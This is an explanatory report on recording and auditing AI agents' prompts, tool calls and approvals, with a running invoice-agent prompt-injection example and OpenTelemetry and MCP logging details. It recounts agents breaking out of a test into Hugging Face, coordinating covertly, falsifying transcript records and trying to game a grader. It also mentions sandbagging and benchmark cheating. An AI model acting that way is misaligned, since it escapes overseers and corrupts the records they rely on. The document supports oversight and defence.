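An execution record shows that something happened. Many alarming prompts have no effect because the model refuses, the agent lacks permission or the requested service is unreachable. Execution records can also cover effects that the agent's own trace misses. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent installs a scheduled task that later opens a connection to the attacker. Tracing tools such as LangSmith capture the original exchange and the installation but miss the task's later run, the command shell it starts and the network connection, because these occur outside the agent framework.

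Execution records are also harder for the agent to falsify, because another system writes them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, and three similar agents. All four enforced file access at the same privilege level as they processed input. If an attacker takes control of such an agent, it may be able to alter a transcript stored on the same machine. The advantage of execution records depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only send mail can't rewrite the mail service's log, but one with administrative rights over a cloud account may be able to turn logging off.

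An authentic record can still mislead readers about who caused an action. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and US and foreign partner agencies published guidance on agents. As TechInformed reports, the guidance describes someone with few privileges manipulating a trusted agent into doing what that person could not do directly. The action runs under the agent's identity, so it may look legitimate in the audit log.

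A company can enforce many useful rules using execution records alone, without storing any prompts. If it forbids its invoice agent from emailing anyone outside the company, the sender and recipient in the mail service's record are enough to establish a violation, no matter who asked for the email. It can enforce a ban on deleting production databases the same way.

Other rules depend on what came before the action. *AgentLoupe* gives the example of writing to the file that holds a computer's scheduled tasks, which may be harmless or malicious depending on the request behind it. Nian and colleagues formalize the general point that if every relevant record lacks a field that a rule needs, nobody can decide from those records whether the agent complied, however many events they contain. This applies to agent-side traces too. If a log of prompts and tool names omits approvals, nobody can tell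 from it whether a person approved a call. Suppose the invoice company allows outside emails only when the user has asked for them. Even if the mail service recorded every email the agent sent, the company couldn't tell from those records which ones broke the rule.

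## What can investigators not establish without the earlier stages?

Nian and colleagues state precisely when a missing field makes a rule impossible to check, and a company can apply their condition to a log before anything goes wrong.

### A rule that nobody can decide

Suppose the invoice company's rule is that no invoice may leave the company without the user's approval. Call this rule π, and let F be the set of fields needed to check it. Let S be the steps of the run whose records could help, such as the email itself and any step at which the user approved something. For each step s, the log L preserves some set of fields, R(s). Checking the rule against the log has three possible outcomes: comply, violate or undecidable, written ⊥. The result is:

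If some field f in F is missing from R(s) for every step s in S, then π(L) = ⊥.

The proof is that an investigator can decide the rule only by finding every field in F somewhere in the relevant records, so F must lie within the union of all the sets R(s). If f is in none of those sets, it isn't in their union. Nian and colleagues say the result is not deep, but it explains why logging more events can't make up for a missing field.

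The table applies the result to the invoice rule. The mail service's record is the Exchange record described earlier. The last column assumes that the harness logs approvals as well as tool calls.

| What the rule needs | Mail service's record | Log of full tool calls | Harness log with approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether an attachment is an invoice | No, only the subject and size | Usually, from the file names | Usually, from the file names |
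| Whether the user approved | No | No | Yes |
| Which email the user approved | No | No | Only if the approval entry holds the call's identifier |
| Whether approval came before sending | No | No | Only if both entries hold a time |

If the agent emails a colleague, investigators need only the recipient field, because nothing left the company. For the email to the outside address, they cannot settle the question from either the mail record or the log of tool calls.

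The condition identifies logs that are certain to fail, but other logs can also be inadequate. Suppose the agent sends two outside emails and the log contains one approval with no identifier. The relevant records contain the approval field, but nobody can tell which email the user approved.

Missing entries are also ambiguous. If the harness writes an entry only when a user approves something, a missing entry could mean that the user never approved the email or that the harness failed to log the approval. Nian and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for whole phases of a run and treat it as an open measurement problem. A company can reduce it by having the harness write an entry for every outgoing email, including those for which it didn't request approval.

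The result also covers only structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields. In the version of the invoice story where the user types a second message asking for the invoices to be sent outside, the user never clicks an approval button, so somebody has to read the message and decide whether it counts as approval.

A legal duty to keep logs doesn't guarantee that they contain the fields investigators need. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting security incidents that involve agents. It notes that the EU's AI Act requires logging throughout a high-risk system's lifetime but prescribes no fields for tool calls, writes to an agent's memory or delegation to other agents. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, a company could keep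 the required logs and still be unable to check its own invoice rule.

### Recording an action and reconstructing it

Nian and colleagues separate two measures that are easy to confuse. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all. Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the log preserves for the actions it covers:

coverage = recorded actions / all relevant actions

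fidelity = average over recorded actions of (necessary fields recorded / necessary fields)

Suppose the invoice agent lists the folder, reads 40 invoices and sends one email, making 42 actions. To reconstruct each action, an investigator needs the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the time. A gateway that logs every call but redacts the arguments and result, as Amazon's does in the sample event described earlier, would have a coverage of 42/42, or 1, and a fidelity of 2/4, or 0.5. A log that stored only the email call, but in full, would have a coverage of 1/42, about 0.02, and a fidelity of 1.

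Neither log would contain the planted paragraph, because the gateway redacted it and the other log left out the file reads. The fidelity score gives every field the same weight, so 0.5 may make the record look more useful than it is, since the missing half here holds nearly everything an investigator would want.

Gaps in time call for similar caution. Nian and colleagues measure the size of the gap separately because a log covering 90% of a run's phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

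### Different causes, same outcome

After checking whether a rule was broken, the company often also needs to know what to fix. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort causes into system factors (such as training or faulty harness code), contextual factors (such as a planted instruction) and cognitive errors (such as overlooking or misreading an input). They use "cognitive" for flaws visible in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that it thinks like a person.

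They then match each kind of record to the causes it can help identify. User prompts and outside content, such as web pages, help identify contextual factors, while logs from the harness's components help identify system factors. For cognitive errors, the useful parts of an activity log are the model's reasoning text, responses and actions, and details such as timestamps and identifiers. In the invoice example, the company could change the code of a badly written hook, but that would not fix a planted paragraph or a model that picks the wrong address.

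Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as their case study. It was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These failures would need different fixes. They write that an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning text to determine which failure occurred. To judge Microsoft's patch, the investigator would also need documentation of Copilot's defences and how they changed.

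Public incident databases can't replace missing logs of the earlier stages, since many of their entries come from news articles. Ezell and colleagues cite an example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. One followed unexpected braking and the other followed a misread stop sign, but a database without those details might list the same cause for both.

Even a complete record of one run may not show where an instruction came from, because some agents store notes in a memory that persists between conversations. Suppose the invoice agent reads the planted paragraph in March, saves it as a note about how to process invoices, and follows it in May. The context from May would contain the instruction, but as the agent's own note. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want incident reports to include reads and writes to memory, which Ezell and colleagues' framework does not list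 separately.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular vulnerability in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also investigated, sending two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days.

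According to The Decoder, METR had already set out questions that an independent investigation of such an incident should cover, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning evolved and whether they tried to deceive people. A company can answer the first two from its configuration records, but the questions about reasoning and deception depend much more on what the agents wrote.

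#### What system activity revealed

System activity triggered the alarms. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected a machine scanning network ports inside the research environment. Another followed on July 5, after heavy agent activity had made an internal service unavailable. Responders then found an unauthorised user account and configuration changes that pointed to an administrator-level compromise. The attack on Hugging Face's production systems ran from July 11 to 13. On July 19, the monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests, which nobody had yet connected to Hugging Face.

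Investigators linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face by matching identifiers. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response. Its investigation had also found the hostname of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Investigators could establish this link without knowing the agents' goals. They could also establish much of the damage without knowing them, such as code running on 41 Hugging Face servers and the download of four private code repositories, because the attacked systems could log these effects.

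The early alerts were harder to interpret. In June, responders traced the port scan to an ExploitGym run and discovered that its agents were using a shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI adds that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the agents' communication. The messages were on OpenAI's own servers at the time, so better logging would not have been enough unless someone also read the messages and acted on them.

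#### What required messages and reasoning text

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on over 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning text. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. From Hugging Face's logs, an investigator could see many requests, but not that one agent had assigned hundreds of tasks to others. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, METR found nine that had received work originating with this coordinator.

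The messages also helped explain why the agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. This strongly suggests that apparently impossible tasks drove much of the activity. OpenAI could calculate the 93% figure only by connecting the messages to the tasks it had assigned.

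A false belief about grading may have mattered just as much. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without exploiting the programs as instructed. According to METR, they thought an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for this. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the flags would have been accepted. Investigators can see from an execution record that the agents searched for information about the grader, but not why the agents thought they needed it.

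Reasoning text also showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. Some expected the board's research to be useful to many agents and were generally inclined to help their peers. An investigator with only the network requests could not tell these agents from ones that had mistaken Hugging Face for part of the test.

#### The disputed motive

Accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they were searching its datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. It also quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the grader worked, not to steal answers.

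As the target, Hugging Face can't easily determine from its own logs what an agent wanted. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent read ten protected rows of a dataset used to evaluate models. The access record would be the same whether the agent wanted answers or clues about grading. The agents could already produce the flags, and many were confident their tasks were impossible, which fits METR's interpretation better.

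Yet OpenAI also had the reasoning text, and its report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The several hundred agents may have had different motives, and reasoning text may not reveal a model's actual motive. METR's conclusion is more specific and better explained than OpenAI's, but it is still an interpretation.

### Gaps in a very large record

METR had records of far more of the earlier stages than most investigators get, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times and no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the action times within the available time and computing budget. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. In Nian and colleagues' terms, coverage was high, but the transcripts lacked a field needed to establish the order of events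 across agents.

To find out how much activity was missing from the transcripts, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It estimated that its dataset held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the run, sometimes because a container had reset. METR could check this only because it had the board's messages as a separate record from the transcripts.

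METR also found clear evidence in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, that an agent had falsified a recorded tool call. In one, the transcript showed a different word from the one the command should have printed. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones. OpenAI, however, states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different logs or different runs. Either way, if an agent can alter a transcript, investigators need a separate record of what the system executed.

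The incident also allows a rough comparison between a partial record and a fuller one. On its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, selected because the agents had used the message board. METR had first thought the label "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of a large project. It learned only on the third visit that PHASEONE was an agent's name, usually that of the coordinator mentioned above. By then METR had also had more time and could question OpenAI's researchers, so the extra transcripts may not be the only reason it corrected the mistake. But a sample chosen by looking for harmful actions is likely to leave out agents that mainly organised or persuaded others.

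Even with access to all this text, METR could not easily understand it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and METR spent roughly $400,000 worth of API credits to have AI agents analyse them. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. In one case, an agent had given malicious code a harmless-sounding description when submitting it to a private Hugging Face repository, and the analysing agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR expects that its analysis contains other errors it did not catch.

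### When the discovery comes late

Investigators may not know for weeks or months that there is anything to investigate. Suppose the invoice agent sends its email to the outside address in April, and the company learns of it only at the end of July, when a supplier complains. If the company deletes its transcripts after 30 days, it will have nothing left from the run.

Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for longer when they violated its policies. Pustozerova and colleagues are similarly concerned that the AI Act's minimum retention period of six months may run out before anyone notices an attack built up gradually.

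After the July attack, OpenAI could review reasoning text and outputs from millions of earlier training and evaluation runs because it had kept them. It found that agents had sometimes improvised ways to communicate during training. The rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply in one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Records of completed tasks alone would have been a poor basis for this search, because some of the agents had completed their tasks by cheating.

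Delay can also make a surviving record less trustworthy. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that hosted it and could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they materially changed the record, but could not rule it out.

### Recovering information from what remains

Sometimes an investigator can replace a missing log with other evidence. The invoice with the planted paragraph may still be in the folder, and the user can say whether they sent a second message. These sources help only if the file hasn't changed and the user remembers correctly.

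Nian and colleagues report experiments on implicit execution tracing, a method that tries to determine which of several agents wrote each part of a text. It uses a secret key for each agent to slightly alter the probabilities with which that agent's model chooses words. Readers don't see this signal, but an auditor who has the keys can move a window along the finished text, score each passage against each key and look for the points where the best match changes.

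The tests used groups of four to six agents, arranged as a chain, a star or a tree. The method attributed 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. The passages it marked overlapped with the true ones by 81–84%, and its similarity score for the order in which agents' passages followed one another was 0.91–0.95. The method does not recover which agents sent messages to which.

Nian and colleagues then made the task harder by removing all agent identifiers. Agent-level attribution fell to 21.51–24.45%, compared with 0–4.17% for the baseline methods. If the measure were simply the share of correct guesses, picking one of four to six agents at random would score 17–25%. The baselines scored well below that, so the measure is probably stricter, but attribution scores in the low twenties are still not a sound basis for blaming a particular agent.

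The method also works only if somebody plants the signal while the models are writing, so it can't help investigate an agent that ran without it. For the single invoice agent, it could at best confirm that the agent wrote the email, which the company already knows. Nian and colleagues, who developed the method, do not present it as a substitute for logging. They state that if a field is missing from every record and left no trace in the surviving content, no later analysis can recover it. The user's approval of an email could easily be such a field.

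### What logs add to benchmark scores

Benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare agents, have the same weakness as execution records, because a typical benchmark checks only whether the agent reached the right result. If the ExploitGym agents had submitted the flags they had worked out, their scores would have risen, and only the transcripts would have shown that they had not done the task as intended.

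*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares findings from hundreds of agent logs with published evaluations. It reports that some scores were too high because agents had looked up answers in blog posts, found the benchmark's dataset online, or copied a later version of the code from a project's history. An agent can pass the same tests by repairing a bug itself or by copying the official repair.

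Kirgis and colleagues cite other scores that were too low. A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one benchmark by 16%, and an overly strict grading rule understated Claude Opus 4.5's result on another by 17%. In some evaluations, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Such failures may come from a missing tool or a badly designed harness, and investigators cannot tell which from the final score.

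In their case study, Kirgis and colleagues used τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They measured performance with pass^5, which requires the agent to succeed in all five attempts at a task. In the logs, they found mistakes by the simulated customers, as well as errors and ambiguities in the tasks. They concluded that these problems had caused the benchmark to understate the performance of frontier agents by nearly 50%. They also found specific failures that were not visible in the overall score and that they think would probably be catastrophic in real use.

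These examples show that serious scoring errors occur, but not how common they are across benchmarks, because Kirgis and colleagues collected cases where somebody had found a problem. They argue against relying on better benchmark design alone, because designers can't anticipate every shortcut and reading existing logs costs much less than running more evaluations.

A better grader would also miss some of what matters for safety. In one cited case, OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately underperforming on a test and then answered honestly. Its final answer would have been the same if it had never considered underperforming.

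How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues explain that a few confirmed cases may be enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases. They advise evaluators to focus on not missing any such cases, because they are rare and easy to verify.

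## How can instructions and tool calls be captured?

A company can record these fields at five practical places on the path from the user's message to the service that acts: a library inside the agent program, hooks in the harness, a gateway in front of the model, a gateway in front of the tools, and the tool service itself. The table shows what each can record if the operator sets it to keep full content.

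| Capture point | Context | Model's output | Harness's check | Arguments sent to the tool | Tool's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the agent program | Yes | Yes | If developers instrument the check | For the tools it covers | For the tools it covers |
| Hooks in the harness | In pieces | Parsed tool calls | The hook's own decision | Unless another hook changes them later | Yes |
| Gateway before the model | As the harness sends it | Yes | No | No | Once it enters the next context |
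| Gateway before the tools | No | No | Only the gateway's own checks | For tools behind the gateway | For tools behind the gateway |
| Tool service | No | No | No | As received | Yes |

### A library inside the agent program

A library loaded into the agent program can access almost anything the harness holds in memory. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes such a library for Python agents. When the program starts, the library replaces each public method of the agent object with a wrapper. The wrapper logs a start event with the method's name and a summary of its arguments, runs the original method, and then logs a second event with the duration and a summary of the result. If the method fails, the wrapper logs the error and passes it on to the program.

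AgentTrace divides its records into three groups. Operational records cover the agent's method calls. Cognitive records cover prompts, the model's responses and any reasoning text the library can find in them. Contextual records cover exchanges with outside systems, such as web requests and database queries, which the library captures by patching common Python packages. Every record has a timestamp, a trace identifier and a span identifier. For the invoice agent, the call to the method that sends email would appear in operational records, the prompt containing the planted paragraph in a cognitive record, and the web request to the mail service in a contextual record.

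The division is sensible, and Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) adopted it in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* for a system that inspects risky actions before they run. But AlSayyad and colleagues report no measurements, so their work doesn't show how much of a real run the library captures. Wang and colleagues class that work as an unrefereed workshop poster.

The design also has gaps. A summary of the arguments could leave out the names of the attached invoices. A tool that uses a package the library doesn't patch may produce no contextual record, and the developer gets no warning. AgentTrace writes its records to local files when it can't export them, and its logging failures never stop the agent. This helps reliability, but the agent can keep working for days while the security team receives no records.

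The library also cannot record most programs that a tool starts. In the 52 coding-agent sessions that *Aegis OS* (2026) analysed, 4,318 of 11,070 shell commands (39%) were compound commands or contained an inline script, so one recorded call can start several programs.

### Hooks in the harness

Hooks suit a company that uses a commercial agent whose code it can't change. One hook receives the parsed call before the tool runs, and another can receive the result afterwards. A hook that also decides whether to allow a call can log the calls it denies.

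A hook usually doesn't receive the assembled context. It may receive the user's message at one point and a file's contents at another, so an investigator has to work out how the harness combined them and whether it later shortened them.

If one hook logs a call's arguments and another rewrites them, the logging hook may run first and record arguments that were never executed. A logging hook can also crash or time out. Some harnesses then stop the call and others continue with it, so the operator should break the hook on purpose to see which happens. If hooks are configured on an employee's own machine, the employee, or an agent with access to the settings file, may be able to remove them.

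### A gateway before the model

A gateway between the harness and the model receives each request in its final form. If Codex has replaced a long conversation with a shorter version, the gateway records the shorter version that the model read. The harness needs little change beyond a new address for its requests, and one gateway can serve agents written in several programming languages.

Such a gateway doesn't record what the harness did with the model's answer. If a hook denies the email, the gateway records the model's tool call and then, in the next request, a tool result reporting the denial. If the run ends at the denial, there is no next request, so the log ends with the tool call and doesn't show whether it ran.

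Requests don't always contain the whole context, either. Some providers keep the conversation on their own servers, so the client can send just the new message and a conversation identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives Bedrock's agent sessions and OpenAI's Assistants threads as examples. To find the planted paragraph, an investigator would need the earlier request that delivered it. The gateway also misses text that the provider adds afterwards, such as OpenAI's system message for Codex, and requests from agents that call the provider directly. Datadog found such agents among its own systems.

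### A gateway before the tools, and the tool service

A gateway between the harness and the tools records each request after any hook has changed it. But a file reader built into the harness doesn't use the gateway, so the agent could read all forty invoices without leaving an entry there.

How much the gateway records depends on whether it reads the body of each request. Since July 2026, MCP has required clients that connect over its web transport to repeat the operation and the tool's name in the request's headers. This lets gateways route requests without reading the body (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026), but a log built from the headers alone would, for example, include the tool name "send_email" but not the recipient.

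If the gateway stops working, the company must either cut off the agent's tools or let calls through unrecorded. Cutting off access seems better for a mail tool that can send to outside addresses. A company might let unrecorded calls through for a tool that only looks up exchange rates.

The tool service is the only one of the five capture points that can log what happens after the request arrives. A mail service, for example, could record that one recipient address was a mailing list and that it delivered the invoices to twelve people. OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, describes MCP servers as black boxes because companies can usually see only the client's side, such as which tools the model picked.

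The service receives only individual requests, though, and has to work out which belong together. The July revision of MCP removed the session header that servers could have used for this, according to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*. The revision also deprecated the protocol's own logging feature, with a twelve-month window. A service now depends more on identifiers that the client chooses to pass.

A company that runs its own harness can get most of what it needs by using a library to log the model's exact input and output where the harness calls the model, and by recording each exact tool request just before it leaves the harness. Without access to the harness's code, the closest substitute is the two gateways, supplemented by hooks for built-in tools. In either case, the tool service's own log is worth keeping as a check. If the mail service recorded eleven emails from the agent and the harness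 recorded ten, the harness's log is incomplete. METR used the same kind of comparison to estimate the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts.

### Aegis, a checkpoint for calls that may never run

Nian and colleagues developed Aegis, a checkpoint for tool calls. It extracts the text from a call's arguments, including nested ones, scans that text for signs of danger, and then applies the operator's rules. It can allow the call, block it, or hold it for a person to decide. Aegis writes its record before the tool runs, so it logs blocked calls as well as executed ones.

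The entry shows that Aegis allowed a call, not that the call succeeded. The tool could still crash, or the mail service could reject the address, so a company also needs the result from the harness or the tool service.

Aegis works with 14 agent frameworks. In Nian and colleagues' tests, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 benign calls (1.2%). The 48 attacks are not a random sample of what an agent will meet, and even if they were, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. Attackers who know how the scanner works can also write tool-call arguments to get past it.

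The false alarms may matter more in daily use. The invoice agent makes 42 calls in a run. If each had a 1.2% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 40% of runs would have at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.012)^42 ≈ 0.40

Real calls aren't independent, and a company can adjust its rules, so this is only a rough guide. But people who have to approve harmless calls several times a day may start approving everything.

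A check that looks only at arguments could easily miss the invoice email, because its arguments contain no suspicious command. A simple rule that holds every email that sends attachments to an outside address for approval would catch it, and would leave a record even if the person then approved it.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

A company that captures records at several points needs them to use the same names. OpenTelemetry publishes conventions that specify each span's name and the attributes (named fields) it should contain.

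A span for a model call is named after the operation and the model, such as "chat gpt-4". It can record the model requested, the model that answered, settings such as temperature, the reason the model stopped, and the input and output token counts. A span for a tool execution is named "execute_tool" followed by the tool's name, and can record the call's identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds an "invoke_agent" span for a whole agent run, with the agent's name, version and conversation identifier. It also distinguishes an agent running as a remote service from one running inside the calling program.

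OpenTelemetry's conventions define separate opt-in fields for the system instructions, the messages sent to the model, the messages it returned, the tool definitions, and each tool's arguments and result. Instrumentation should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. By default, a library that follows the conventions would record that the invoice agent ran a tool called "send_email", how long the call took and whether it failed, but not the recipient.

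Operators who want to keep the content can put it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, since it allows stricter access rules for the text than for the timings. A library can offer a function that receives the full content and uploads it. This function should run even for spans discarded by sampling, so a company that keeps one trace in a hundred to save money could still have every prompt available to investigators. OpenTelemetry had not yet settled how a span should refer to text stored elsewhere.

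Applications often run tools in their own code, which automatic instrumentation may not cover, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans for those tool calls by hand. The operations predefined in its conventions include running a tool and retrieving documents, but not checking a call against a policy or asking a person for approval. A company that wants to record denied calls has to define its own span for them.

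The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that by August 21 they were still marked as in development and had no official release. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes up to version 1.41, which added a count of reasoning tokens and split the agent-run span in two. OpenTelemetry also asks existing libraries to keep using their older field names until an operator opts in to the new ones. Two libraries in the same company can therefore both follow the conventions and still use different names for the same field, so someone has to check which name each library uses before writing an alert that depends on it.

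### Passing a trace identifier to the tool

When a tool runs on another server, its spans join the agent's trace only if the agent sends the trace identifier with the request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a field for this, called _meta, which accompanies the arguments. A now-final MCP proposal sets three key names for the field: traceparent, tracestate and baggage. It mainly documents what some implementations already did. The names had to be standardized because a server that looks for "traceparent" will not find an identifier that a client stored under a longer, prefixed name.

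The Model Context Protocol gives the example of a weather tool call with this value:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two digits are the version of the format. The long string is the trace identifier, which every span in the run shares, and the shorter one identifies the span that made the request. The last two digits indicate whether the caller may have recorded that span. A server that reads this value can make its own span a child of the agent's.

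The identifier travels in the message body because MCP also works between two programs on one machine, where there are no web headers. Clients send it by convention, but the protocol doesn't require it and a server can ignore it. The identifier also isn't proof of origin, because the client supplies the value and another program could copy it.

### Defaults in coding agents

Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI can all export OpenTelemetry data, but in late 2025 all three left this export off by default. When an operator turned it on, Gemini CLI included the text of the user's prompts by default, while Claude Code and Codex withheld it unless the operator changed another setting. These settings change between versions, so a company should run a test prompt through its installed version and check what data it exports. The prompt text is also often only what the user typed, which in the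 invoice case would not include the planted paragraph.

Claude Code and Codex also save session transcripts on the user's machine. If no other logging is configured, these may be the fullest record available, but the agent could alter or delete them.

Support for passing trace identifiers to tools also varies. Documentation on pkg.go.dev (2026) shows that Docker's agent puts them in MCP's _meta field only when telemetry is on.

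### The events of Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems and can act to fix them, is a useful example of a schema in a real product. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes nine types of event, which the agent logs automatically to a monitoring resource in the customer's account. Four of them bear most directly on the stages discussed here:

| Event | What it records | Main fields |
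|---|---|---|
| ModelGeneration | Each call to a model | Agent, model, input and output tokens, conversation |
| AgentToolExecution | The start and end of each tool call | Tool name, arguments, result, call identifier |
| ApprovalDecision | A person's approval or rejection of a proposed action | Fields shared by all events |
| AgentResponse | Each response sent to the user | Fields shared by all events |

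The other five cover the start and end of agent sessions, routing between agents, handoffs, incidents, and commands run through Azure's command-line tool. Every event includes identifiers for its trace, span, parent and conversation, so a customer can follow one request from beginning to end.

Each tool call produces two events, ToolStart and ToolEnd, which share a call identifier. A start with no matching end suggests that the tool crashed, that it is still running, or that the end event was lost. If the agent logged only completed calls, none of these calls would appear in the log.

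This product records more than OpenTelemetry does by default, because its listed fields include tool arguments and results. For a model call, the listed fields include the number of tokens but not the input text, although Microsoft presents the events as a full audit trail from user message to response. Tool results would supply some of that text. If the agent read a log file containing a planted instruction, the instruction could appear in ToolOutput. An investigator still couldn't tell from these fields whether the harness had shortened the file before the model received it.

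Microsoft also doesn't list a call identifier among the fields for approvals. Customers who rely on approvals should test whether they can match each decision to the call it concerned.

### What to save for each step

To reconstruct a step, an investigator needs a record of the model's full input and output, and of everything that happened before the tool received its request. The table compares these items with OpenTelemetry's fields.

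| Item | OpenTelemetry field | Recorded by default |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context | Input messages and system instructions | No |
| Model and settings | Requested and responding model, temperature and others | Yes, where available |
| Tool descriptions | Tool definitions | No |
| Raw model output | Output messages, in structured form | No |
| Parsed arguments | Tool calls within the output messages | No |
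| Approval, denial or edit | No predefined operation | No |
| Arguments sent | Tool call arguments | No |
| Result | Tool call result | No |

**Context.** The company has to save the context as the harness sent it, after any truncation or summarising. OpenTelemetry requires messages to be in the order they were sent, but it also lets libraries filter or shorten them, so an operator has to check that the content field is complete. Zhang and colleagues' auditing model receives the agent's own text in full but only a truncated version of ordinary tool output, such as web pages. This saves tokens, but a log truncated the same way could lose the planted paragraph.

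A company should save both the model name it requested and the version that answered, because a request for a general name may be answered by a particular version. It should also save the settings, which matter for rerunning a step. One such setting is the seed, a number that some providers accept to control randomness. OpenTelemetry describes the seed only as making the same result more likely, so one rerun that turns out differently proves little.

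A model picks a tool partly from its description, which can contain planted instructions. An investigator can't rely on getting that description from the server later, because the server's operator may have changed it. The model may also have received an outdated description, because MCP's July revision lets clients cache the tool list for a period the server sets.

The model's raw output is worth keeping alongside the parsed arguments because the parser can introduce errors. Suppose the model writes a mail call that lists the recipient field twice, first with a colleague's address and then with an outside one. Many parsers silently keep only the last value. If the log has only the parsed arguments, the model appears to have chosen only the outside address. OpenTelemetry asks libraries to convert arguments from text to structured data where they can, which makes them easier to search but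 can remove this kind of evidence.

When a person approves a tool call, the log entry should record the call's identifier, the time, the person's name, and the text shown on their screen. If the approval window displayed "Send invoice summary?" and hid the recipient, the click is much weaker evidence that the person agreed to that recipient. For an edited call, the company needs the arguments from before and after the edit. OpenTelemetry can store the model's version in the output messages and the final version in the tool span, but only if the library reads the final version after all the hooks have finished.

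Some tool-call arguments can't be interpreted on their own. Zhang and colleagues found ten unsafe runs that their system missed and a more expensive audit of every action caught. In two of them, the missed action was a click in a web browser. The benchmark had recorded the page element's number but not its text, so the monitor couldn't tell what the agent had clicked. "Click element 14" is an exact record of the request, but interpreting it requires a saved copy of the page. A file name has the same problem once the file has changed.

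### The invoice run as a span tree

Suppose the invoice company has added a hook that denies any email with an attachment to an outside address unless the model states a business reason. If it does, a person has to approve the email. One invoice contains the planted paragraph. The run might produce the tree below, where indentation shows each span's parent. The tree uses two-digit numbers in place of real span identifiers, which are 16 characters long.

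```
Trace 6e0c41d29ab84f7f9c3b5d1e72a8f604

01  invoke_agent invoice-agent       conversation conv_18
    02  chat                         writes call_01
    03  execute_tool list_files      call_01, succeeded
    04  chat                         writes call_02 to call_41
    05-44  execute_tool read_file    call_02 to call_41, succeeded
    45  chat                         writes call_42
    46  check_call send_email        call_42, denied by hook
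    47  chat                         writes call_43
    48  check_call send_email        call_43, approved by user
    49  execute_tool send_email      call_43, succeeded
        50  tools/call send_email    request 57, connection lost
        51  tools/call send_email    request 58, succeeded
```

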